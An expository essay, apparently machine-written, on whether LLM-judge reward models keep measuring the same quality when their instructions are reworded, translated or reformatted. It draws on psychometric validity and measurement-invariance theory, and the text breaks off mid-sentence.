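# Does a Prompted Reward Model Measure the Same Construct Across Framings?

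## What a prompted reward model is and what it is said to measure

A reward model gives a response a score that stands for its quality. Language model developers use these scores to rank responses and to train other models. Two kinds are common. A *classifier reward model* learns from human preferences to output a single number, and needs no written criterion. A *prompted reward model* is a language model given an instruction, such as "Rate the accuracy of this answer from 1 to 10", and the number it writes is the score. People who use such a model for evaluation usually call it an LLM (large language model) judge. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job, and that two research communities have developed separate vocabularies for it.

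A team can easily reword a judge's written instructions, translate them, or ask for a yes or no instead of a number, and the judge will still return a verdict. But the new verdict may not measure the same thing as the old one.

### Scores learned from preferences

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the classic method for building a classifier reward model. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking of K responses yielded K(K−1)/2 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The team removed the last layer of a language model and trained the rest to output one number per response.

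The link between the numbers and the pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. Write p for the user's prompt, x⁺ for the preferred response, x⁻ for the rejected one and s for the score. Then

$$P(x^+ \succ x^- \mid p) = \frac{\exp s(p,x^+)}{\exp s(p,x^+) + \exp s(p,x^-)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[s(p,x^+)-s(p,x^-)]\right)}$$

Training adjusts the model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding 5 to every score would change nothing and the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that the example answers its labelers wrote averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes a reward model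 as a proxy that comes from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

The recipe is still in use. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of reasoning models, the developers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 82,000 preference pairs and treated its output as a proxy for "quality". The meaning of "quality" depends on the labelers' judgments, and labelers do not always agree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A general preference can also leave out how well a model follows instructions. After training against the Nemotron reward model, one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 71.7 to 89.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of alignment with human preferences, but fell from 66.3 to 45.5 on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys literal instructions. The developers attribute part of the fall to a conflict between the qualities people prefer and strict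 obedience to instructions.

### Scores produced by an instruction

A prompted reward model puts the criterion in writing. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, write its score as

$$J(p, x; r)$$

where J is a fixed judge model, p the user's prompt, x the response and r the rubric, the written criteria that tell the judge what to score and how. They treat the rubric as the specification of a measurement, so that one judge with two rubrics counts as two evaluators. It is convenient to let r stand for the instruction exactly as the judge receives it, down to the language and the answer format.

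DeepSeek-GRM, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is an example of a prompted reward model. Its default instruction lists four general criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance), with a range of points for each degree of success. The model first writes additional weighted criteria for the query, which Liu and colleagues call principles. It then writes a critique that compares the responses against these principles. Finally, it gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text.

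The developers first fine-tuned the model on sampled judgments, discarding those that disagreed with the known preference. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. When a query had two or more responses, the reward was +1 if the model gave its highest score to the best one and −1 otherwise. This reward depends only on which response scores highest, so it does not train the model to give a 7 the same meaning across queries.

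The principles a judge uses affect its accuracy. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemma-2-27B only principles that had already led to correct verdicts, its accuracy on a set of hard chat comparisons rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. GPT-4o's rose from 76.1% to 77.8%. Choosing those principles required knowing the right answers, so an unaided judge might not reach these accuracies. DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles on every run, so a rerun can change the criterion along with the score. In one worked case, the judge compared two programs three times, with their order reversed in the last two runs. It scored the correct program 8, 9 and 10 and the other 8, 5 and 7, so the correct program won by 27 to 20.

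DeepSeek later stopped using classifier reward models for hard-to-verify tasks when training *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Instead, the model being trained also serves as a generative reward model, using rubrics to score the outputs.

### Where the scores go

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) follows an earlier survey in sorting the uses of LLM judges into evaluating models, improving them, and constructing data. Evaluation is the most visible use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 17.1% used an LLM judge for at least part of the scoring. In data construction, a judge decides what goes into a training set. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* used an auxiliary language model to check responses for which no correct answer was on record, and filtered out those that looked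 poor.

A system can also use scores at inference time through best-of-N selection, in which it samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports consistent improvements from best-of-N selection and from revising responses under a judge's guidance. In reinforcement learning, the score is used as the reward, and training shifts the model towards whatever scores higher.

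These uses depend on different properties of the score. Best-of-N selection only needs the score to rank responses to the same prompt correctly. A filter with a cut-off, or a benchmark that compares this year's average with last year's, also needs the same response to keep getting the same score.

### Construct, reliability and validity

A *construct* is a quality that a score should reflect but that nobody can observe directly, such as factual accuracy. Chehbouni and colleagues take from political science a four-step process for turning a concept into a number. For accuracy, it starts with the everyday idea in all its senses. A researcher narrows this to a working definition, such as "every statement agrees with the shop's published policy". The third step is a scoring procedure, here the judge and its instruction, and the fourth is the scores themselves. A mistake at any step is not visible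 in the final score.

*Reliability* concerns random error, while *validity* concerns systematic error. A reliable procedure gives the same result when repeated on the same response. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest.

An example slightly extended from Roy and colleagues shows how a judge's scores can be repeatable without measuring what they are meant to measure. A customer asks a shop how long they have to return a pair of headphones, and the policy allows 30 days for electronics. A warm, fluent answer says 60. A judge whose vague rubric asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer gives it a 9, and does so again on each of twenty reruns. A curt answer with the correct 30 days gets a 6 every time. The scores are perfectly repeatable, but they track polish rather than accuracy. *A Judge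 Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the extreme case to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading.

Something close to that happened in a test described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). The researchers took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and reversed the meaning of the rubric while keeping each conversation and response the same. A judge that follows its rubric should then reverse its verdict. The judge did so in 16.8% of cases for responses by the model Gemma and 32.2% for responses by LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed rubrics and the researchers checked them only by reading, so faulty reversals may explain some of the failures but are unlikely to explain most of them. A reliability study of the same judge would have counted many of these unchanged verdicts as evidence of reliability.

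A judge can apply its instruction competently and still measure the wrong thing if the instruction does not match the construct. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents such a case in a system of several cooperating AI agents. The researchers wanted to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but their judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's reports of a teammate's mistakes. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the error under the same scoring, so agreement between judges did not protect against it. Because the error was more common in one arm of the experiment than in the other, it biased the comparison rather than only adding noise.

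### What counts as a framing

A *framing* is one way of asking the judge for a given judgment. It consists of the instruction's wording, language, and format, which includes the rating scale and whether the judge receives one response or two. The headphones answer can serve as a running example, with factual accuracy as the construct.

| | Instruction | Main change from (a) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
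| (a) | "Rate accuracy 1 to 10" | none | a number |
| (b) | "Does this answer contain errors?" | wording and scale | yes or no |
| (c) | the first instruction in Finnish | language | a number |
| (d) | "Which of these two answers is more accurate?" | one response becomes two | a choice |

Framings (a) to (c) are pointwise, meaning that the judge scores one response at a time, and (d) is pairwise. None of the changes is quite as simple as the table makes it look. A "yes" in (b) is unfavourable, so anyone comparing it with (a) has to reverse the answer first. Framing (b) also asks a slightly different question, because an answer with one trivial error contains errors but may still deserve an 8. For (c), the translator has to choose a Finnish word for "accuracy", and the obvious candidate, *tarkkuus*, also means "precision".

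Researchers often make such changes without treating them as changes of measurement. Chehbouni and colleagues traced how different papers asked judges to score "fluency" on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries. The original human raters compared five summaries at once on a scale of 1 to 5. One later paper used a scale of 1 to 3 with its own definition of fluency, another used both 1 to 5 and 1 to 100, and a third gave no definition and asked either for a score from 1 to 10 or for the better of two summaries. Liu and colleagues' templates also vary. Those for scoring from 1 to 10 and for picking the best response share the same four criteria, but the one for marking a single response 0 or 1 replaces three of them with clarity and accuracy. If the best-response and 0-or-1 templates give different results, the difference could come from the format or from the criteria.

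Rerunning a prompt differs from changing its framing because a rerun keeps J, p, x and r fixed, so any difference comes from the randomness in how a language model picks its words. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that agreement across repeated samples at one prompt measures this noise, and that only varied phrasings can show whether decisions depend on the phrasing. Averaging repeated scores reduces the noise. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, combined repeated scoring with task-specific criteria and gained up to 13.5 percentage points of accuracy on a reward model benchmark. But a hundred runs of (a) only give a more precise estimate of what (a) yields and provide no information about (b).

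Replacing the judge is a different kind of change, since it alters J but not r. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) studies this with eight judges, including a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2. In their audits, Roy and colleagues measure the three kinds of change separately, with one statistic for agreement between judge models, one for reruns and one for paraphrases of the rubric.

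How much rewording makes a prompt a new instrument is debatable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, extra line breaks and swapped synonyms as small disturbances that a sound judge should withstand, but treats a full rephrasing as a new measurement instrument that needs to be tested separately. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the original and rephrased prompts measure the same construct. Two different instruments can measure the same thing, as mercury and digital thermometers do, but their agreement has to be checked.

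### Four things a changed score can mean

Suppose a team scores four answers to the headphones question under (a), then switches to another framing and gets different numbers. A simple model of the score helps to sort out what may have happened:

$$J(p, x; r) = a_r + b_r \, q(p, x) + e$$

Here q is the quality that the judge responds to, a sets the overall level, b sets how much the score changes with quality, and e is random error. The subscripts mark what may depend on the framing. The numbers below are invented, and each of the last four columns shows one kind of change on its own.

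| Answer | Under (a) | Noise | Strictness | Scale | Construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, curt | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| One small slip | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Several errors | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| "60 days", very friendly | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

*Noise* is a change in e. It would also have appeared in a rerun of (a), and it shrinks as the team averages over more runs.

A change in *strictness* shifts *a*, so every answer loses a point and the order stays the same. Psychometricians call a rater's strictness "severity". The shift doesn't affect best-of-N selection, but a filter that keeps answers scoring 8 or above now drops the second answer.

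Changing the *scale* alters b. The gap between the best and worst answers has shrunk from 8 points to 4, though their order is again unchanged. A one-point improvement now represents twice as much improvement in quality as before.

In the last column the *construct* has changed, because q is now a different quality. The judge rewards friendliness, and the answer with the invented 60-day window scores highest. The average score is 6, the same as under (a), so a team that looked only at averages would miss this change but notice the harmless-looking one-point drop in the strictness column. Comparing the order of the answers is better but not conclusive. Noise can reorder answers of similar quality, and if the friendly answers in a sample are also the accurate ones, a judge of friendliness and a judge of accuracy will rank them alike.

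## Which changes of prompt should leave the score alone

Before counting a change in a judge's score as a mistake, we have to decide whether the change of prompt should have affected the score. Scores should stay the same when a team replaces "rate" with "score" in the prompt, but a team that asks for friendliness instead of accuracy wants different ones.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues define the two cases for edits to a response. Write c for the criterion, T for an edit to the response x and y* for the correct verdict. The edit is *construct-preserving* if it leaves the correct verdict as it was, and *construct-changing* if it alters it:

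$$\text{preserving: } y^*(Tx,c)=y^*(x,c)\qquad\quad \text{changing: } y^*(Tx,c)\neq y^*(x,c)$$

Which changes should leave the score alone depends on the criterion. Rewriting a chatty answer in formal prose preserves the construct when the judge scores accuracy, but changes it when the judge scores tone. The size of an edit doesn't show whether the score should change, because replacing "some" with "all" can make a true claim false, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave its claims unchanged.

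Two probabilities then describe a judge. *Invariance*, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after a preserving edit. *Sensitivity*, R, is the probability that it changes after a changing edit:

$$S=\Pr[J(x)=J(Tx)]\ \text{ for preserving } T,\qquad R=\Pr[J(x)\neq J(Tx)]\ \text{ for changing } T$$

A perfect judge has S = R = 1. A judge that gives every response a 7 has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R would give both of these useless judges 0.5, so Chen and colleagues always report both values.

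Neither S nor R puts a bound on the other. For any s and r between 0 and 1, a hypothetical judge could keep its original verdict with probability s after a preserving edit and change it with probability r after a changing edit. That judge has S = s and R = r. Because the two rules cover different edits, s places no limit on r. This proves that a high S implies nothing about R, but it doesn't show that real judges fill the whole range, because the hypothetical judge recognises the type of every edit and no real judge does.

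### How often judges miss a real change

To measure both numbers, Chen and colleagues chose a narrow construct: whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. A language model made small edits to scientific sentences. Some edits widened the scope of the claim, for example from one population to a larger one, and others made the claim stronger, such as by deleting "may". As controls, the model changed the formatting, formality or word order without changing the claim. A model from a second family checked the edits, and the judges came from still other families.

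Three people then labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. For each pair, they decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. A pair entered the test only if the majority saw the intended effect, which left 246 pairs with a changed claim and 96 controls.

Leaving this decision to a model would have spoiled the experiment. In an earlier version, the checking model could veto edits, and it rejected 12 out of 12 edits that made a claim stronger. Each time, its output described the change in wording as unimportant. Human annotators also disagreed too often about two kinds of control edit, both of which lengthened the sentence, so these were excluded. One annotator thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it, while the other two almost never did.

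Seven judges graded the sentences on a scale. S and R both depend on the cut-off between verdicts, so the researchers set the cut-offs themselves and compared all judges at an S of at least 0.90. On average, the judges changed their verdict after 5.5% of the harmless edits (S = 0.945) and 32% of the meaningful ones (R = 0.319). They respond to the construct, but miss about two meaningful changes in three. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with R = 0.561 at S = 0.917. Llama 4 Scout was steadier, with S = 0.979, but its R was only 0.093. Judges noticed widened claims more often (38%) than strengthened ones (26%), and they missed deleted hedges most often.

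A judge may also detect a slight overstatement without crossing the cut-off, so R can understate what judges detect. The experiment covers one construct in English, and the paper pools its four domains without naming them. Therefore, 0.319 is not a general measure of LLM judges' sensitivity, but a gap this wide on such a simple construct means that we can't safely infer a judge's sensitivity from its steadiness.

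### Edits to the instruction

Chen and colleagues hold the criterion fixed and edit the response. A change of framing does the opposite: the response stays the same and the instruction r becomes Tr. The two conditions carry over. Rewordings should not move the scores, and new criteria should:

$$S_{\text{ins}}=\Pr[J(p,x;r)=J(p,x;Tr)]\ \text{ for rewordings},\qquad R_{\text{ins}}=\Pr[J(p,x;r)\neq J(p,x;Tr)]\ \text{ for new criteria}$$

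In the second formula, only responses whose correct verdict differs between the two criteria can count towards R_ins. If an answer about the headphones is both correct and friendly, it deserves a high score for both accuracy and friendliness, so a judge that gives it a 9 both times is not making an error.

The reversed medical rubrics in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* are an extreme test of this kind, and the judge seldom reversed its verdict. A companion experiment suggests that the instruction was only part of the problem. The researchers kept the rubric fixed and replaced a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of those responses may not have satisfied or violated the rubric as intended, but a judge that misses changes in the answer will also appear insensitive to changes in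 the rubric.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests both conditions on judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent broke a written safety policy. The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning: changing the syntax, swapping phrases (such as "must not" for "is prohibited from"), and moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: how binding the rules are, what they cover, their exceptions, who bears the burden of proof, the default verdict, and the level of risk that counts as a violation. A rewrite passed only if all three found all six points unchanged. For the other condition, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks.

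They also reran identical prompts to measure noise. The middle column below shows the flips that equivalent rewrites caused beyond that noise.

| Judge | Flips on a rerun | Extra flips, equivalent rewrite | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
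| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

In Weng and colleagues' data, judges respond more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although the paper concludes that the two responses are comparable in strength. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, a lenient policy flipped more than four times as many verdicts as a rewording did, and 515 of the 516 flips under lenient policies went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. Cosmetic changes are still a problem, but a smaller one, concentrated in one kind of rewrite. Moving the exceptions to the front flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond noise, and between 6% and 7% of Claude's and Gemini's.

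They also found that 18% to 43% of all flips happened on clear-cut cases under equivalent rewrites, and they treat these flips as outright failures of measurement. But three of their five main types of rewrite were equivalent, and half of the cases in the main sample were clear-cut, so about 30% of randomly scattered flips would fall in that category. The share for GPT-5.6-sol, which had no extra flips, was 31%.

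### Do reward models follow a new criterion?

A judge that responds to a strict or lenient policy can still fail to follow a different kind of criterion. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to apply whatever criterion the user writes, and built a benchmark, RABench, to test this. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set 50 aside for the benchmark. Ten language models answered each prompt with a given principle to follow. Four strong models scored and ranked the answers, an algorithm extracted the ordering they mostly agreed on, and two people checked the result. This produced 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

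RewardAnything, with 8 billion parameters, ordered 81.9% of the pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 reached 82.5%, and the best of three classifier reward models reached 71.4%. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, their model still got 67.4% right, because some answers are better than others under almost any principle. That makes 67.4% a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing, and knowing the principle raised the model's accuracy about 14 points above it.

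The scores may be high partly because of how the benchmark was labelled. GPT-4.1 helped produce the labels, and RewardAnything was trained on data labelled by the same procedure. The human check only partly addresses this concern, because the checkers could reject a ranking but did not write their own.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrincipleBench, a test of the same ability whose labels all came from people. Its 487 items cover seven criteria, including clarity, accuracy, relevance and absence of repetition. In each item, one response meets the criterion and the other does not, and three annotators agreed on both judgments. The best model given the criterion scored 91.6%, and a classifier reward model that was not given it scored 89.7%.

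That difference amounts to about nine items, and it does not show that the criterion-reading model ignores its instructions. When Wang and colleagues gave it "accuracy of information" as the criterion for every item of JudgeBench, another benchmark, instead of a criterion suited to each category, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, so the text of the criterion clearly affects its scores. The problem is with the pairs, because in ordinary data the clearer response also tends to be more accurate and more relevant, and a model can pick the better response without knowing the criterion. On the accuracy items, a classifier beat the criterion-reading model by 91.5% to 89.4%. Reading the criterion gave the clearest advantage on repetition, where the criterion-reading model scored 100% and the classifier 89.7%.

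A harder test would present one pair under two criteria that favour different responses. The curt answer with the correct 30-day window should beat the friendly answer with the invented 60-day window on accuracy, and lose to it on friendliness. A model that scores responses the same way under both criteria must get one of these wrong. Neither RABench nor PrincipleBench reports scores for such reversals, so their totals are accuracies, not estimates of R_ins.

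### Is a new prompt a new instrument?

When a prompt's wording changes but the criterion is meant to stay the same, one view treats the template as an implementation detail and defines the instrument as the judge together with the meaning of the instruction. Every evaluation involves hundreds of small wording choices. If each one created a new instrument, correcting a typo would make this year's benchmark scores incomparable with last year's, and no finding about a judge would apply beyond one exact prompt.

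Some evidence supports this view. Equivalent rewrites caused no extra flips in GPT-5.6-sol, the only large frontier model in the study by Weng and colleagues. For the smaller judges, safety scores under the original and rewritten policies had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of exam grading, found that when judges had a rubric, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in scores. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer it contained. Without a rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. If a few facts in the prompt largely determine the score, the phrasing around them should matter little.

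The opposing position is that each template is its own instrument. Roy and colleagues build their PReMISE framework on this idea, counting one judge with two rubrics as two evaluators. They argue that a training run or a leaderboard uses the scores that a judge produces with a rubric, never the intention behind the rubric. They audited six ways of obtaining reusable rubrics. Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ extract criteria from human preferences, AgentEval writes them from a description of the task, and PReMISE uses its own procedure to discover them in preference data.

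For the paraphrase test, a model wrote five versions of each criterion with the same meaning. One judge applied all of them to the same 500 pairs of responses, and the researchers computed the rank correlation between the results. The agreement column gives Krippendorff's α across three judge models, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement.

| Source of rubrics | Pairs with a flip in five reruns | Correlation across paraphrases | Agreement between judges | Accuracy on human preferences |
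|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 37.8% | 0.544 | 0.558 | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.9% | 0.365 | 0.319 | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 25.9% | 0.585 | 0.513 | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 34.6% | 0.592 | 0.358 | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 28.1% | 0.702 | 0.582 | 68.2% |
| PReMISE | 26.3% | 0.597 | 0.531 | 65.0% |

No source does best on every measure. Auto-Rubric gives the most repeatable verdicts when the same prompt is rerun but the least stable ones under paraphrase, so checking it only with reruns would be misleading. This may be because its criteria apply to only 3% of prompts. A judge that mostly sees irrelevant criteria has little reason to change its verdict, and when verdicts vary little, correlations have little to measure. The paraphrase correlations also include ordinary rerun noise, so a value of 0.6 does not mean that wording accounts for all of the missing agreement. It is still far below what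 one would expect if paraphrases were interchangeable.

The last column could mislead in the other direction, by making six very different sets of criteria look like one measurement. All six predict human preferences about equally well, within four points of one another, but a judge of accuracy and a judge of clarity can both predict which answer people prefer while measuring different things.

Other findings also favour treating different prompts as separate instruments. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the response and that criterion stay the same. Weng and colleagues tried a second safety policy and found that GPT-5.4-mini, the steadiest of their four small judges under the original policy, became the least steady. *Agreement Without Alignment*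 (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric increased agreement among LLM judges but not their agreement with humans.

Much of the dispute comes from treating "same instrument" and "same construct" as one question. Treating a new template as a new instrument is safer, because readers cannot reliably tell from the text which rewordings will leave a judge's scores unchanged. Even three annotators checking six points approved rewrites that flipped verdicts. A modest experiment can then test whether the new template still measures the old construct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) proposes a procedure for replacing the judge model that would also suit a new template. The team scores a fixed set of responses under both versions. If the scores have only shifted by a constant, a correction is enough. If the ranking of the responses has changed, the team should rescore everything, and if the new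 scores no longer separate good responses from bad, it should not use them. A corrected typo will normally pass such a test, so the typo objection is much weaker.

### Is there a construct to preserve?

All of this assumes that "the same construct" means something. Philosophers and psychologists have given three quite different accounts of what it means.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden defend a realist account in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), on which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise. On this account, two prompts measure the same construct if the same attribute causes the differences in both sets of scores. A correlation between the two sets is not enough to show that it does. Edits like those of Chen and colleagues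 come closer to the evidence a realist needs, because they change the attribute while keeping most other things fixed, so researchers can see whether the score changes with it.

Realism works well for the accuracy of the headphones answer, because neither the shop's policy nor the answer's agreement with it depends on the judge. It is harder to apply to "helpfulness". If nothing in the world corresponds to helpfulness in general, no prompt can measure it validly, and the question of whether two prompts measure it equally has no answer.

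Samuel Messick's chapter *Validity* (1989) locates validity in the interpretation of scores rather than in the test itself. Evidence and theory support, to some degree, a particular interpretation and use of the scores. When a prompt changes, the question is whether the evidence that supported reading the old scores as accuracy also supports reading the new ones that way. It can support using the new scores to choose the best of several answers but not to report a pass rate. This view fits engineering practice and doesn't require anyone to decide whether helpfulness exists. Borsboom and his co-authors object that it confuses whether a test measures an attribute with whether anyone has good grounds for saying so, since a judge could track accuracy perfectly before anyone had checked.

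The physicist Percy Bridgman held the strictest view. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he argued that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations people use to measure it. On this view, called *operationalism*, length measured with a rod and length measured with a light beam are two concepts, and physicists use one word for both because the results agree where the methods overlap. Similarly, each prompt given to a judge defines a separate concept, such as "accuracy according to template 17".

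Roy and colleagues treat each rubric as a separate evaluator, which resembles operationalism, but their audit looks for responses that score highly while violating what the criterion was meant to capture. A strict operationalist cannot describe such a case. If accuracy just is what template 17 yields, then the 60-day answer that gets a 9 is accurate by definition. This is a serious objection to strict operationalism, because the reason for testing a judge is that its scores may be wrong. Bridgman's caution about names is easier to accept. Until someone has compared two templates on the same responses, calling both outputs "accuracy" is a guess.

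### Three hard cases

**"Helpful" and "useful to a beginner".** Roy and colleagues merge two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. A reply that cites the clause of the returns policy and its exclusions may help a shop assistant but baffle a first-time customer, so these two criteria stay separate. A judge that gave identical scores under both prompts would be showing low sensitivity, even if it looked stable. But if every user of the system is a beginner, the longer phrase only spells out what "helpful" already meant, and on Messick's account the scores could support the same interpretation. A realist can take "useful to a beginner" more seriously than "helpful", because it at least specifies whom the response should be useful to.

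Whether replacing "accurate" with "free of errors" preserves the construct depends on the responses being scored as well as on the words. To find agreement between annotators who used different words, Wang and colleagues grouped criteria whose numerical representations in a language model were similar, giving "correctness" and "accuracy" as an example of terms to match. Under the stricter merging test, "accurate" and "free of errors" differ, although they look like synonyms. "I'm not sure, please check your receipt" contains no errors, but it is hard to call it an accurate statement of the returns period. Among answers that all name a number of days, the difference mostly disappears, except for trivial slips that make an answer fail "free of errors" but only slightly reduce its accuracy. A realist would then say that both prompts measure one attribute, as a thermometer and a frost alarm both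 respond to temperature. A check on one dataset may therefore not hold for another with more evasive answers.

Adding "be strict" to the prompt changes which verdicts are correct, so the definition at the start of this section counts it as construct-changing. This is awkward, because the judge may still be measuring exactly the same quality with a higher threshold. Weng and colleagues avoid the problem by describing the change as a shift in threshold, which should move verdicts in one direction. Their judges behaved that way, but safe-or-unsafe verdicts cannot show whether the threshold moved or the judge began to weigh other things, since both can turn passes into fails.

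The wording of the strict instruction also matters. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) has judges choose between two responses under a strict rubric, which lets them reject a response for any material error in fact or in following instructions. This rule can change which response wins, because a detailed answer with one material error loses to a sparse answer with none, even if a lenient judge might have preferred the detailed one. Taking a point off both responses would never change the winner. A judge told only to "be strict" could apply the rejection rule, lower every score equally, or penalize spelling. Only graded scores for the same responses, with and without the phrase, can show whether the judge just became stricter or began to measure something else.

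## Levels of measurement invariance

Changing a reward model's prompt raises a problem that psychologists faced long before language models existed. When a publisher translates an intelligence test or sells it for a new age group, the scores stay on the same scale, but they may not mean the same thing. If they do, the test has *measurement invariance*. Invariance comes in levels, and the level a reward model reaches determines which comparisons between framings are sound.

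### The general definition

The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to Gideon Mellenbergh, one of the three realists of the previous section. Meredith wrote it for groups of people. With framings in place of groups, q for the quality of a response, x for its score, f for the framing and F for the distribution of scores, it becomes

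$$F(x \mid q, f) = F(x \mid q) \quad \text{for all } x, q, f$$

Measurement invariance means that responses of equal quality have the same probability of receiving each score under every framing. For example, if 70% of the headphones answers with exactly one small slip get an 8 under one framing, 20% a 7 and 10% a 9, then invariance requires the same percentages under every other framing. The percentages must also match across framings at every other level of quality.

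Meredith points out that a test can be invariant across one kind of grouping but not another, so a judge might be invariant across rewordings but not across languages. Invariance can also fail when groups are divided more finely. A test that works the same way for men and women may stop doing so once they are also separated by age, and two framings that match over a whole dataset may still differ on long responses.

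The definition requires sameness, not correctness: a judge that scores nothing but politeness under every framing can satisfy it perfectly.

### Four levels

Comparing whole distributions at every level of quality is rarely feasible, so researchers usually work with the straight-line model from the first section. Factor analysts call its a the *intercept* and its b the *loading*. They also want several scores for each framing, one per criterion j:

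$$x_{jf} = a_{jf} + b_{jf}\,q + e_{jf}$$

For accuracy, the criteria might be whether the answer gives the right number of days, whether it states the exclusions correctly, and whether it invents any conditions. The error e averages zero, and its variance is θ. Each level of invariance adds one requirement to those above it:

| Level | What must match across framings | What a team can then compare |
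|---|---|---|
| Configural | which criteria reflect the quality, and in which direction | correlations |
| Metric | also the loadings | differences between scores |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | average levels |
| Strict | also the error variances | single scores against a pass mark |

At the configural level, scores from different framings are not comparable. But the correlation between the score and, for example, response length stays the same if we add a constant to every score or multiply every score by a positive number. Only noise lowers the correlation, and a team that knows how noisy each framing is can correct for that noise.

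At the metric level, the expected score gap between two responses is b(q₁ − q₂), with the same b under both framings. The intercept cancels, so a half-point gap means the same improvement under both. If the intercepts are also equal, the expected score for a given q, a + bq, is the same under both framings, and average scores become comparable. Meredith calls this third level *strong factorial invariance*.

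### Four framings and a pass mark

The four framings below are invented and separate from instructions (a) to (d) in the first section. The error is left out, and z is politeness, where 0 is neutral.

$$A = 5 + q \qquad B = 4 + q \qquad C = 5 + 0.5q \qquad D = 5 + 0.6q + 0.8z$$

| Answer | q | z | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, curt | 3 | −2 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| One small slip | 2 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.2 |
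| Several errors | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| "60 days", very friendly | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6.6 |

If the pass mark is 6, a response needs q of at least 1 under A and at least 2 under B or C. Three responses pass under A, but only the first two pass under B or C.

B and C agree here only because their lines cross at q = 2. With a higher cut-off of 7, B requires a q of 3 and C requires a q of 4. A team that compared the two framings at a single cut-off could easily mistake them for interchangeable.

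A and B have the same loading but different intercepts, so they reach the metric level. A and C have the same intercept but different loadings, so they reach only the configural level. Both mismatches can be corrected. Adding 1 to B's scores gives A's scores, as does doubling the distance of C's scores from 5.

No such formula turns D into A. Under A, B and C, the gap between two responses is a positive multiple of their gap in quality, so the better response always scores higher. Under D it is

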